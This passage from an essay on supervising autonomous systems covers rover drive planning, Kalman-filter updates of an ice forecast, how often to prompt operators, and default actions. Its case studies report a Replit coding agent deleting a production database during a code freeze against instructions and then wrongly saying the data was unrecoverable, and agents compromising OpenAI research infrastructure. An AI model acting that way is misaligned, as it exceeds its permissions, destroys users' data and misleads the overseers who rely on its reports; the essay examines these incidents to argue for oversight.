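Even so, longer plans go out of date. On sol 709, Curiosity was crossing a field of sand ripples called Hidden Valley when its wheels slipped much more than on earlier ripples. According to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024), the rover took a few sols to get back to the entrance, and the team decided to avoid large ripple fields in future. The rover would therefore never take that route to any decision points the team had planned for the far side. The team seems to have made an ordinary planning error, judging the crossing safer than it was because of experience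 on easier ripples.

Teams also handle much of this informally. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who worked on Curiosity or its successor, Perseverance. Some routinely shared late news about the rover's condition so that the team could drop an activity that was no longer possible and move on to a longer-term goal. Others pushed for an observation to go first because the team would need it for a decision the next morning. The second habit is particularly useful because a planned decision point does little good if the team lacks the evidence to decide. The mission created some of these coordinating roles only months after operations began, when the need had become obvious.

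Rovers are also taking over some of the replanning. *Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) describes software that lets Perseverance adjust when an activity fails or ends early or late. This saves time, but a checkpoint set for a particular hour may then come at the wrong stage of the work. Successful adjustments can also hide problems. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues argue in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* that ground teams will need to reconstruct what a spacecraft decided and why, and to look for anomalies that those decisions conceal. For example, a rover that works around a weakening battery might deliver every picture on time until it can no longer compensate.

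### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

In December 2025, generative AI planned a rover's drives on another planet for the first time. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to NASA. Anthropic's Claude models used orbital images and slope data to produce the waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables.

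None of the four failures occurred. People reviewed the route while they could still change it, and they had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that these pictures showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. They made only minor changes elsewhere.

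After the commands left Earth, the operators could only wait for the results. The rover chose its own path around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a tool that lets planners see afterwards why it chose one path over another. On a drive of about 200 metres, the human review probably still covers most of the important choices. JPL hopes that AI will help with drives of a kilometre or more, where more of those choices could fall between the waypoints that people approved from orbital images. The review would then be on time and correct but miss many of the important choices.

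### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a *production database*, the live data that a service depends on. The agent's user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody may make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it "unacceptable". According to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin also said the agent had instructions not to change any code without permission.

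Lemkin's rule was a decision point, and applying the four questions would have revealed no problem with it. The trigger was clear, there was plenty of time to ask, and every option was open. But the rule existed only as an instruction, so nothing stopped the agent when it went ahead without asking. To Lemkin, this looked like a decision point that is never reached, even though the point was not obsolete.

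The agent then told Lemkin that the old data could not be restored, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it anyway. The agent may have invented the answer or not known about the recovery tools. A supervisor who believed the agent might have chosen between rebuilding the database and abandoning it, without considering recovery, which was the best option. When a system reports that an option has closed, and a lot depends on that option, someone should check the report independently.

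The cause was a technical fault combined with a design that let it do damage, and there is no sign of a nonlinear effect. Masad's remedies fit this explanation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its recovery system, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan without touching live code. The separation matters most because it does not depend on the agent following an instruction.

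### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives one of the few figures for how often people step in during everyday work. Over the six months before September 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would take, not how long the agent ran, so people have less time to step in when the agent works faster.

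The figure does not distinguish between planned consultations and unplanned corrections. A researcher may have stepped in because the agent made a mistake, because the original request was unclear, or because an early result suggested a better idea. So it doesn't show how many interventions came from nonlinear effects, planning errors or technical faults. It also covers only tasks that an AI classifier judged successful, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. Some failed tasks might have succeeded if someone had stepped in.

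Even on tasks that ended well, the initial instructions were often not enough. Researchers can't make up for this by watching everything. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once. Someone supervising several tasks should expect to step in on some of them and keep time free to do so, even on days with no planned decision point.

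Some interventions also have to cover more than a single task. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions. A researcher who reviewed only the finished work from each task could easily have missed the problem.

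## Keeping the forecast current with data assimilation

A supervisor needs a current forecast of the mission to answer the four questions about a decision point. By day 10, the forecast that the survey vessel's planner made in port is out of date, but the vessel has measured the ice around it and satellites have photographed the rest. *Data assimilation* corrects a model's forecast with new observations, giving less weight to those that are more uncertain.

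Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues (2017), in *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences*, describe it as standard practice in weather forecasting and increasingly common in work on the ocean and climate. It runs in a cycle:

1. A model forecasts the present state of the world from the last estimate, and also forecasts how large the error is likely to be.
2. Instruments observe part of that state.
3. The software moves the forecast towards the observations, by an amount that depends on how uncertain each of them is.
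4. The model starts its next forecast from the corrected estimate.

Observations alone would not be enough, because a weather centre may have about ten million of them for a model with about a billion variables. The model has to carry information from places with instruments to places without them. The survey vessel has a similar problem, because it can measure the ice nearby but its next decision depends on ice it will reach in two days.

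### One update of the ice edge

Suppose the forecast for day 10 puts the ice edge 100 km north of a reference point, with a variance of 16. The variance is the average squared error, so the typical error is its square root, 4 km. A satellite image puts the edge at 108 km with a variance of 4, or a typical error of 2 km. A common method called the *Kalman filter* first works out how much weight the observation should get:

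weight = forecast variance / (forecast variance + observation variance) = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8

It then corrects the estimate and its variance:

new estimate = 100 + 0.8 × (108 − 100) = 106.4 km

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 16 = 3.2

The estimate moves most of the way to the observation because the image is more precise than the forecast. The new typical error is about 1.8 km, smaller than either original error. This holds only if the two errors are independent. If the forecast had started from the same misread image, combining the forecast with the image would add little.

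The next forecast makes the estimate less certain again. In the earlier example, errors in the ice forecast double every two days, so the variance quadruples, from 3.2 to 12.8. The planner also adds an allowance for the model's own errors, say 3.2. By day 12 the variance is back to 16, and another image of the same quality would bring it down to 3.2 again.

Without new images after day 10, the typical error would reach 8 km on day 14, 16 km on day 16 and 33 km on day 18. The planned routes can tolerate 32 km, so this forecast is good enough for the decision on day 12 but not quite for the one on day 18. Without the image on day 10, the error would have reached 33 km on day 16, so one image delays this error by only two days. Most of the benefit comes from repeating the cycle.

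### Testing whether the model still fits

The software can also check whether the forecast and the observation are compatible. If both variances are right, the difference between the two should have a variance of 16 + 4 = 20. The test divides the squared difference by that number:

8² / 20 = 3.2

If the model is right and its errors follow a bell curve, the result will exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The observation at 108 km passes. An observation at 112 km would give 12² / 20 = 7.2, and a result that large should occur less than 1% of the time. This would suggest that the model may be wrong, although a misread image or an underestimated variance could produce the same result.

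The supervisor needs a separate test to raise this alarm, because the filter's variance does not depend on how far an observation falls from the forecast. Given an observation at 112 km, the filter would put the edge at 109.6 km with a variance of 3.2, the same variance it gave after the observation at 108 km. The formula for the new variance uses the two earlier variances but not the observation itself.

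A 5% limit also produces false alarms. If the vessel compared one observation with the forecast at each of its 120 contacts, about six comparisons would fail even with a perfect model. The supervisor might respond to a single failure by checking the image. Two failures in a row are more serious, because they should happen by chance in only about one in 400 pairs of consecutive comparisons.

A steady error can pass the test at every observation. Suppose five successive observations each put the edge 8 km north of the forecast. Each scores 3.2 and passes, but the differences add up to 40 km. The variance of that total should be 5 × 20 = 100, so the score is 40² / 100 = 16, far above the limit. The model has probably left something out, such as a current. To catch this kind of error, the supervisor should test the running total as well as each observation.

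### Running many forecasts at once

The Kalman filter gives the best possible estimate when the model is linear and all the errors follow bell curves. Sea ice meets neither condition very well. The filter is also hard to use with large models, because it has to record how the error in each variable relates to the error in every other. A model with a billion variables would need a table with a billion rows and a billion columns.

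*Ensemble* methods avoid the table by running the model many times from slightly different starting points. The spread between the runs shows how uncertain the forecast is, and comparing them shows which quantities vary together. If the runs with a more northerly ice edge also have a wider channel to the south, an observation of the edge can correct the estimate of the unmeasured channel. The *ensemble Kalman filter* uses these relationships to correct every run before the runs continue.

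In a small ensemble, distant places may seem related by coincidence, and the spread may be too narrow. *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (2015) describes the usual remedies. *Localisation* weakens the relationships between distant places, and *inflation* widens the spread by multiplying the forecast variances by a number slightly larger than one.

Ensembles are particularly useful near a threshold. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs leave the southern channel 10 km wide and the other 40 close it completely. The average width is 6 km, enough for a vessel that needs 5 km, but no run has a channel of that width. The operator needs to know that the channel has a 40% chance of being closed. The filter's correction step handles such a split less well. *Data Assimilation With An Integral-Form Ensemble Square-Root Filter* (2025) explains that Kalman filters work only with averages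 and covariances, so a correction could leave some runs with a half-open channel that would never occur.

### Recalculating the decision points

When the ice forecast is updated, someone has to work out what it means for the decision points before the supervision plan can change. The supervisor can simulate the rest of the voyage once for each run in the ensemble and note whether each choice comes up, when, and which options are open. Later points depend on the operator's earlier answers, so the supervisor has to repeat the simulations for each likely answer.

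These invented results come from 100 runs on day 10. The last three rows assume that the vessel goes south on day 12.

| Decision point | Runs in which the choice comes up | What the runs show | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12: north or south? | 98 | The vessel reaches the fork between 05:00 and 21:00, instead of at 18:00 | Move the question to 18:00 on day 11 |
| Day 15: enter an eastern channel? | 40 | The plan treated this channel as closed, but it may open | Add |
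| Day 18: is there enough fuel to carry on? | 95 | The ice is too uncertain to say how much fuel the survey will need | Keep, and check again after the next update |
| Day 24: last leg or home? | 3 | A generator fault is using extra fuel, so the last leg is almost certainly out of reach | Delete, and make heading home the default action |

The supervisor should set the lead time by the early arrivals rather than the average. If the average arrival is at 13:00 and the vessel needs two hours to load a new route, the question could go out at midnight and the answer could come at the 06:00 contact. That answer would be too late in every run that reaches the fork before 08:00. Asking at 18:00 on day 11 covers an arrival at 05:00, but the operator has to decide using information that is six hours older.

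The supervisor can delete the point on day 24 even though the ice forecast does not reach that far, because the deletion depends on fuel, which is easier to predict than ice.

Removing an unlikely decision point is not always worthwhile. If the point is triggered by an event, keeping it does almost no harm, because the vessel sends the question only if the event happens. But when the trigger is a date, the vessel sends the question regardless and may offer options that no longer exist.

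Small forecast changes could also shift the timing of every question slightly at each contact, which would make the operator's schedule useless. It seems better to reschedule a question only when its answer would otherwise come too late. After a change, the vessel should confirm which list of decision points it is using, to avoid a mismatch like the one in Remote Agent's asteroid files.

### Watching the facts that a plan depends on

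Simulating the whole voyage again after every observation may be unnecessary. *Plan-execution monitoring* records the facts a plan depends on and reacts only when one of them changes.

*Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that monitors the facts behind the alternatives it rejected as well as those behind its chosen plan. Suppose a planner chose to land a helicopter in Pittsburgh because the weather was bad in Washington, the preferred destination. It should monitor the weather in both cities, because the plan will fail if Pittsburgh becomes foggy and there may be a better plan if Washington clears. The planner can respond to a change by adding steps, cutting steps that are no longer needed or switching to an alternative it had rejected.

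In experiments by Veloso and colleagues, the planner found shorter plans when a new opportunity appeared and avoided plans that a change had made impossible. The changes happened during planning, and most tests used a simple artificial problem. The researchers left open how a planner should decide whether a change is worth acting on.

One answer, from Fritz and McIlraith's *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, is to check whether the current plan is still the best. When their program makes a plan, it stores a formula for the cost of that plan and one for each alternative it considered. In their example, a buyer can choose between two markets and plans to visit the one that is cheaper to reach but charges more. If the order grows, the lower prices at the other market may outweigh the higher cost of getting there, so the program recalculates both costs. If prices change at a market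 that appears in none of the formulas, the program does nothing.

They tested the program on 2,574 changes to a set of shopping problems. In 1,785 cases it confirmed that the existing plan was still the best, and in 105 it found that the plan no longer worked. In the other 684 it called for a new plan, although the old plan was still the best in 340 of those. On average, the check was about 209 times faster than replanning from scratch.

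The old plan therefore remained the best after 83% of the changes. That figure can't be applied to real missions, because the experimenters altered facts systematically, without matching how often those facts change in practice. But it shows that a planner can waste a lot of effort by starting again after every surprise.

A supervisor can use the same idea by writing down the facts behind each decision point. The question on day 12 might depend on the vessel's arrival time, its fuel, the width of the southern channel and the belief that the eastern channel is closed. That belief is why the question lists only two routes. If an observation shows the eastern channel opening, the supervisor knows immediately that an option is missing.

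Some changes will not last. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that the driver will not reach for several hours. The jam may clear by then, so it may not justify a new route. Checking also uses resources, such as the fuel the vessel burns to go and look at a channel. The supervisor has to weigh the resources used against the chance that the result will change the decision.

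### What the method requires

To keep its decision points current this way, a mission needs a model, suitable sensors, a data link, enough computing power and realistic error estimates.

The model has to cover the mission as well as its surroundings. For the vessel, that means including speed, fuel use and equipment along with ice. For an AI agent, the model could be a list of the remaining steps with a success rate for each. Suppose the supervisor starts with an estimate of 90% and gives it as much weight as 20 earlier steps, 18 of them correct. If the agent gets three of the next five steps right, the estimate falls to 21 out of 25, or 84%, and the supervisor can recalculate the schedule of checks. This simple update treats mistakes as independent, so it may react too slowly when they come in clusters.

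Sensors should test the assumptions that a decision depends on. The variances help show where a measurement would be most useful. With an instrument whose variance is 4, measuring a stretch of ice with a forecast variance of 16 reduces that variance by 12.8, while measuring a stretch with a variance of 4 reduces it by only 2. Oceanographers call this approach *adaptive sampling* and used it to direct underwater gliders in Monterey Bay, California, in 2003 and 2006. But if only the stretch with the lower variance affects the choice on day 12, the vessel should measure that stretch.

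The communications link has to carry the right data in time. In *Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution*, Russino, Wang and colleagues describe a proposed lander for Jupiter's moon Europa that would be out of contact for more than 42 of every 84 hours. In one version of the mission, sampling stops at checkpoints until people on Earth allow it to continue. The lander would send "decisional" data, which those people need as context, at the next scheduled transmission. Less important data could wait until the end of the mission, and might never be sent if the battery ran low.

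Computing power determines where the updating can happen. According to Russino and colleagues, the processor on the Perseverance rover is over 1,000 times slower than an ordinary computer chip from 2016, and the rover's scheduler gets only part of the processor's time. A spacecraft like that could hardly run a large ensemble, so people on Earth would have to run it and send up new decision points. But Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, warn that a remote operator of an uncrewed aircraft may be unable to send a good new plan in time if the link is unreliable or the operator's information is out of date.

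Accurate error estimates are probably the hardest requirement to meet. The weight, the consistency test and the ensemble's probabilities all depend on them, and no instrument measures the errors directly.

### SHERPA and the VIPER lunar rover

NASA has built much of this updating into the plans for VIPER, a rover that will look for water ice near the Moon's south pole. *SHERPA* (Balaban, Booth and colleagues, 2025) describes the mission's main planning program. People on Earth will drive the rover, so it has little autonomy, but its mission is long and its deadlines are strict. The battery lasts about ten hours in shadow. The Earth is below the horizon for about two weeks of each month, and before it sets, the rover must park at a *safe haven*, where the Sun never disappears for more than 50 hours at a time.

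SHERPA plans with Markov decision processes. It first finds a plan that should return the most science. It then looks for the points where that plan is most at risk and prepares a contingency branch for each. Users can change the conditions for switching to a branch. Finally, it tests the whole plan in simulated missions with varying speeds, activity times and power use, and with occasional losses of contact.

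The team has already used SHERPA to choose among 88 possible landing sites and to plan for many starting dates. It expects to revise the plan several times during the mission, mostly while the rover is parked. Each new plan will use what the team has learned so far about the rover's performance, how long activities take, the terrain and the depth of the ice.

This updating is looser than a Kalman filter's. Balaban and colleagues describe feeding new information into the planner but give no formula for weighing it against the old. Parking is a good time to update, because the team has up to two weeks to think and the rover is not losing options by moving.

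Nobody has yet tried these updates on the Moon. NASA cancelled VIPER in July 2024, when the rover was already built, but later reversed the decision, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts*. NASA (2026) reported on 20 October that the rover was in final testing and would fly in 2027 on Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1 lander. That date could slip. Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026) reports that Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded in May and that NASA then began looking for another way to launch the first Blue Moon lander. CNA's *Blue Origin pushes New Glenn rocket launch to January, sources say* puts the rocket's next flight in January 2027. A new landing date would change the sunlight and the contact times, and the team would have to recalculate any decision point that depends on them.

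### Machine-learned forecasts

Machine-learned weather models run much faster than physics-based ones, so large ensembles take less computing time. But a model can forecast the weather well and still simulate the growth of small errors incorrectly, and the filter depends on that growth. In one earlier attempt, a filter that used only surface pressure readings worked with a physics-based model but failed badly with a machine-learned one.

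*Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems run on real observations from April and May 2018, with an update every six hours for a month. Both used a physics-based model for the main forecast. One also used that model for an ensemble of 20 runs, while the other used Google DeepMind's GraphCast for the ensemble. The GraphCast version was at least as accurate as the other through most of the atmosphere, but less accurate near the top of the model, where its errors began to grow after about two days.

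The result shows that a machine-learned model can track uncertainty for a month. But a physics-based model produced the main forecast, and the software re-centred the ensemble on that forecast at every update, which may have helped keep GraphCast from drifting. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025) describes an ensemble system without a physics-based model, and reports that such systems are generally hard to keep stable with real observations.

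Other researchers replace the whole cycle. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather, which learn to forecast directly from observations without a separate assimilation step. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes ObsCast, which does this for regional forecasts and was first trained on data from the continental United States. A supervisor could still test such a system by comparing its forecasts with later observations, provided the system also forecasts its own uncertainty.

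### Overconfident filters

A filter that underestimates its errors gives little weight to new data. Suppose the vessel's model assumes that the ice edge never moves. After four days of contacts and 16 observations, the variance will have fallen from 16 to about 0.25. If the wind then shifts the ice and an image puts the edge 8 km from the estimate, the observation gets a weight of only 0.06, so the estimate moves by half a kilometre and the decision points hardly change.

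The consistency test would catch this, since 8² / 4.25 is about 15. But forecasting software often discards observations that are far from the forecast, on the assumption that the instrument is at fault. An overconfident filter would then discard the data that could correct it. The vessel should report every rejected observation to the supervisor.

Overconfidence is common even in well-built systems. In both systems that Toedtli and colleagues tested, the ensemble's spread was smaller than its actual error. If the vessel's ensemble has the same fault, a choice that comes up in 98 of 100 runs may be noticeably less than 98% likely.

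Inflation helps, but too much of it makes the estimate follow errors in the images. If the supervisor raised the forecast variance to 100, for example, the observation at 112 km would score only 1.4 and pass the test.

A filter's estimates can also grow without limit while the real system stays within bounds. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) examines such cases and proposes applying extra inflation when the filter malfunctions, with more as the malfunction gets worse. This failure is easy to see, so it is less dangerous to a supervisor than an estimate that stays fixed at a plausible value.

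### Events and wishes outside the model

Data assimilation can correct only the quantities in the model. The Alaskan survey team could not have learned about the hunting season by measuring the ice. Every run of a model without hunters would have left them out, so agreement among a hundred runs would not have shown that the forecast included everything relevant. The consistency test can detect a missing event only if the event changes something that the instruments measure and the model predicts.

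A better forecast also does not update the operator's preferences. SHERPA takes its users' planning preferences as an input, alongside the maps and the rover model. If those preferences change and nobody enters the new ones, fresh data will only make its plans serve the old ones more efficiently. A planner could treat the survey operator's 0.8 weight on a safe return as uncertain and correct it over time, but only from the operator's own answers.

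## Asking the operator to re-confirm, and acting when no one answers

*Re-confirmation* means asking the operator whether an earlier instruction still holds now that circumstances have changed. Planners can schedule some of these questions in advance, as they do other decision points, but they also need rules for what the system should do between scheduled questions and when the operator doesn't answer.

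### How often to ask

Every prompt takes some of the operator's time, but without prompts the system may follow an outdated instruction for days. A simple model balances the two:

- *c* is the cost of one prompt, including the interruption.
- λ is the average number of divergences per day.
- *L* is the loss per day from following an instruction that a divergence has made outdated.
- τ is the number of days between prompts.

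Prompts cost *c*/τ a day. A divergence is equally likely at any moment between two prompts, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval and costs *L*τ/2. With λ divergences a day, the total is:

cost per day = *c*/τ + λ*L*τ/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−*c*/τ² + λ*L*/2 = 0, so τ = √(2*c*/(λ*L*))

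Suppose each prompt carries a penalty of 1 unit, a divergence occurs every ten days on average (λ = 0.1), and an outdated instruction carries a penalty of 5 units a day. The best interval between prompts is √(2/0.5) = 2 days, or every eighth contact for the survey vessel.

| Interval | Cost of prompts per day | Loss from outdated instructions per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4.00 | 0.06 | 4.06 |
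| 1 day | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 days | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Asking at half or twice the best interval increases the loss by only 25%, so rough estimates of the three inputs are good enough. Asking at every contact loses four times as much as the best schedule. Never asking would lose about 102 units on average over 30 days, even if only the first divergence counted, compared with about 30 units for a prompt every two days.

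The planner can estimate λ from an ensemble forecast. If 18% of the runs leave the plan within two days, λ is about 0.1 per day. This rate may change during the voyage, but the best interval depends on its square root, so a fourfold increase in the rate only halves the interval. The vessel also waits at least six hours for each answer, which adds about 0.13 units a day. This doesn't affect the best interval, because the delay is the same however often the vessel asks.

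### Asking when something changes

If the vessel could detect every divergence immediately, it could send one prompt for each. That would cost 0.1 units a day, a tenth as much as the best fixed schedule.

Real detection is worse than this. With its 5% limit, the consistency test would raise a false alarm about once every five days if the vessel ran it at all four daily contacts. If the test also missed a fifth of real divergences, the missed ones would occur at a rate of 0.02 a day, and the vessel would need occasional routine prompts to cover them. The formula gives an interval of about 4.5 days between those prompts.

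| Part of the mixed scheme | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Prompts after real divergences | 0.08 |
| Prompts after false alarms | 0.20 |
| Routine prompts and the divergences they find late | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.73 |

The mixed scheme is less burdensome than prompting every two days, though the advantage is smaller than it would be with perfect detection. Its routine prompts can also reveal changes that the forecast leaves out. Where mistakes cluster, as in the model by Yan and colleagues, the system should send the next prompt early after an incident.

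Planning programs face a similar trade-off in how often they reconsider their plans. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simulated a grid on which holes appeared and disappeared, and an agent scored points by reaching a hole before it disappeared. "Bold" agents finished each plan before making another, while "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step. In a slowly changing world the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent time on planning that rarely changed anything. As the world changed faster, the advantage moved towards the cautious agents, since the bold ones kept heading for holes that had gone.

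This agrees with the formula, in which a higher λ shortens the interval. But those agents lost only planning time when they reconsidered. A person who has to reconsider too often may also start doing it badly.

### When a single prompt is worth sending

Sometimes the system must either ask now or not ask at all, for example because a choice closes before the following contact. Let *p* be the chance that the instruction is outdated, and *r* the share of outdated instructions that the operator catches when asked. The prompt is worth sending if its expected benefit, *p* × *r* × loss, is greater than its cost:

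*p* > *c* / (*r* × loss)

Suppose acting on an outdated instruction does 40 times as much harm as prompting the operator. If the operator catches 80% of outdated instructions, the vessel should ask when *p*, the probability that the instruction is outdated, exceeds 1/32, or 3.1%. If the operator catches only 20%, the threshold rises to 1/8, or 12.5%. If a divergence occurs every ten days on average, *p* passes 3.1% about 8 hours after the last confirmation and 12.5% after about 32 hours.

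Prompts are therefore less useful when the operator is inattentive. If there is a 10% chance that the instruction is outdated, then after subtracting the penalty for prompting, asking the attentive operator gains 2.2 units, while asking the inattentive one loses 0.2.

It is usually better to send fewer prompts and make each one easier to judge, although the arithmetic seems to favor more frequent ones. An operator who catches a share *r* of problems at each prompt needs 1/*r* prompts on average to notice one, so the average delay grows from τ/2 to τ(1/*r* − 1/2). At *r* = 0.2, the best interval would fall from 2 days to 16 hours. But this calculation assumes that every prompt gives the operator a fresh chance to notice. Someone who approved the same instruction yesterday without reading it will probably do so again today, and more prompts may lower *r* further.

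### The MIT experiments on prompting

Two more MIT experiments showed the drawbacks of frequent prompts, using simulated missions much like those in the test of adjustable objectives. An automated planner lit a button and sounded an alert when it had a schedule it rated better than the current one. In the first experiment, it did this at fixed intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Shorter intervals increased the operators' workload and lowered performance, and the planner frustrated about 35% of participants.

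For a second experiment, reported in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) added a dial that let operators set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each of the 29 participants did three 15-minute missions, with a different starting interval each time.

| Starting interval | Median interval over the mission | Operators who never changed it |
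|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 12 of 29 |
| 45 seconds | 45 seconds | 13 of 29 |
| 120 seconds | 93 seconds | 8 of 29 |

Operators used the dial in 62% of the missions but tended to stay near the setting they were given. Those who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time, even though they could slow the prompts down. Operators destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45 seconds. The area they searched did not differ significantly across starting settings.

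The dial seemed to help with workload, which no longer depended on the starting interval as it had in the first experiment. On average, operators also looked at new plans about equally often whichever interval they started with. But the dial did not improve overall performance, and the average interval an operator chose did not correlate with any performance measure. The experiment therefore gives better evidence against starting with very frequent prompts than for any particular interval.

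These operators were at their screens and had plenty to do. Clare and colleagues suggest that boredom may be why many of them wouldn't wait 120 seconds between plans. The prompts were also about schedules, not about whether the mission's priorities still held. The influence of the starting interval probably carries over to longer missions. Planners should choose it carefully, because many operators will never change it.

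### Routine approval of coding agents

Coding agents may ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command, so their users answer many prompts. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. People who see too many requests begin to approve them without much thought, a problem usually called *approval fatigue*.

The 93% figure does not show how common this is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and the user refuses 70. The approval rate would be 93% whether those 70 included all the harmful requests (*r* = 1) or none of them (*r* = 0). An agent that mostly makes sensible requests should get a high approval rate even from a careful user.

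Experienced users of AI agents often stop approving actions one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving each action with monitoring, which is reasonable for someone watching the screen, but the operator of a distant vessel can't interrupt it between contacts.

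Developers can also reduce the need for prompts. Anthropic confined its coding agent to a *sandbox*, which restricted its network access and stopped it from changing files outside a set area of the computer. Permission requests in the company's own use then fell by 84%. The sandbox reduces the possible loss, so fewer requests are worth the interruption under the single-prompt rule. Near an ice edge, a strict fuel reserve or a closed area on the chart can have a similar effect.

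### What the prompt has to show

A prompt that asks only "Continue as planned?" invites a yes. The operator has been doing other work, perhaps for days, and needs enough information to notice that the plan is out of date. Suppose the survey vessel is on the southern route on day 14 when a channel opens to the east. At noon it could send:

- **What changed:** This morning's satellite image shows an open channel to the east, 12 km wide.
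- **Which assumption failed:** The plan treated this channel as closed until the end of the voyage.
- **The open options:** Stay on the southern route, or enter the channel, which adds about 5% to the survey and uses two more days' fuel.
- **The deadline:** The vessel must have an answer at the midnight contact, because it reaches the channel at 06:00 and needs two hours to load a route.
- **The default action:** Without an answer, the vessel will stay on the southern route.

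The failed assumption is easy to leave out, but it may matter most. An operator who learns that the plan assumed a closed channel can ask what else depended on that assumption. The operator should also be able to give an answer that isn't on the list of options, because they may want the vessel to wait for one more image or may know that another team is working in the channel.

The prompt should also let the operator specify whether the answer changes the standing instruction or applies only this time. "Enter the channel" could mean that the operator now values coverage more than before, or only that this channel looks safe. If the vessel treats a decision about one channel as a new priority, it may take a risk on day 20 that the operator never intended.

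### How long to wait

A system that has asked its operator a question must decide when to stop waiting for an answer. *RIAACT*, by Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, works out when to stop in a simulated city where six fire engines had to split up among several fires before the fires spread. On average, a person made better decisions than the software but took about 3 seconds rather than about half a second.

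Their planner continuously compares the value of waiting with the value of acting, rather than at fixed intervals. In their example, it leaves the decision with the person until 3.6 seconds remain, when a typical person would only just finish in time, and then gives it to the software. If the software has the decision first, it should pass it to the person only if more than 3.9 seconds remain, because the transfer also takes time.

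The same comparison works for slower missions. Suppose waiting six hours for the next contact uses 2 units of fuel, and the operator's answer would be worth 4 units more than the default action. If there is a 70% chance that an answer will arrive, waiting has an expected gain of 2.8 units and is worth the fuel. After two contacts with no answer, there may be good reason to think the link has failed. If the chance has fallen to 30%, the expected gain is 1.2 units, which is less than the fuel used, and the vessel should act.

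It helps if the vessel can distinguish a broken link from a slow decision. The shore station could automatically acknowledge each question, and the operator could reply "received, deciding by midnight". These messages would indicate that waiting for one more contact is likely to bring an answer.

The operator may also answer wrongly, perhaps because they have seen only part of the situation. Schurr and colleagues therefore let the software work to resolve a disagreement with the operator if enough time remained. In simulations with 8.7 seconds left before the fires got out of control, this saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the person's decision. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. The person was also simulated, and the test assumed that half of the software's objections were useful, so it shows how the method works but not how well real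 people and software settle disagreements.

If the survey operator chooses a channel that has since closed, the vessel should report this and ask again, provided there is another contact in time. Otherwise it has to take its default action.

### Continue, hold, return or stop

There is no default action that is safe everywhere.

| Default action | When it makes sense | A case where it is dangerous |
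|---|---|---|
| Continue | Stopping halfway would be worse, as in a narrow channel | OSIRIS-REx goes ahead with its weighing spin and throws out part of a leaking sample |
| Hold | Little will change during the wait, as for a rover parked on firm ground | The survey vessel keeps its position while drifting ice closes around it |
| Return | The way home is open and there is enough fuel | A rescue drone flies home to recharge and leaves a sailor in the water with no beacon |
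| Stop | The next action could do harm and nothing gets worse by itself | The survey vessel shuts off its engine and the wind carries it into the ice |

Stopping is often the safest choice for software. But if an agent stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some records may be missing from both the old and new databases. The agent should finish the move or undo it before stopping.

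A default action should also keep the system out of what Zilberstein calls a dead end. If several actions do this, the planner can choose the one that preserves the most options. The survey vessel might hold its position in open water, continue to the nearest exit if it is in a channel, and return once fuel falls to the reserve. The default therefore depends on both the question and the vessel's state when the answer fails to arrive.

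Planners can also put defaults in sequence. A vessel that reaches the fork without an answer could hold for one contact, then take the southern route if the ice allows, and otherwise go home. A default can go out of date like any other part of the plan, so the supervisor should check it whenever the forecast changes.

### Permissions that expire

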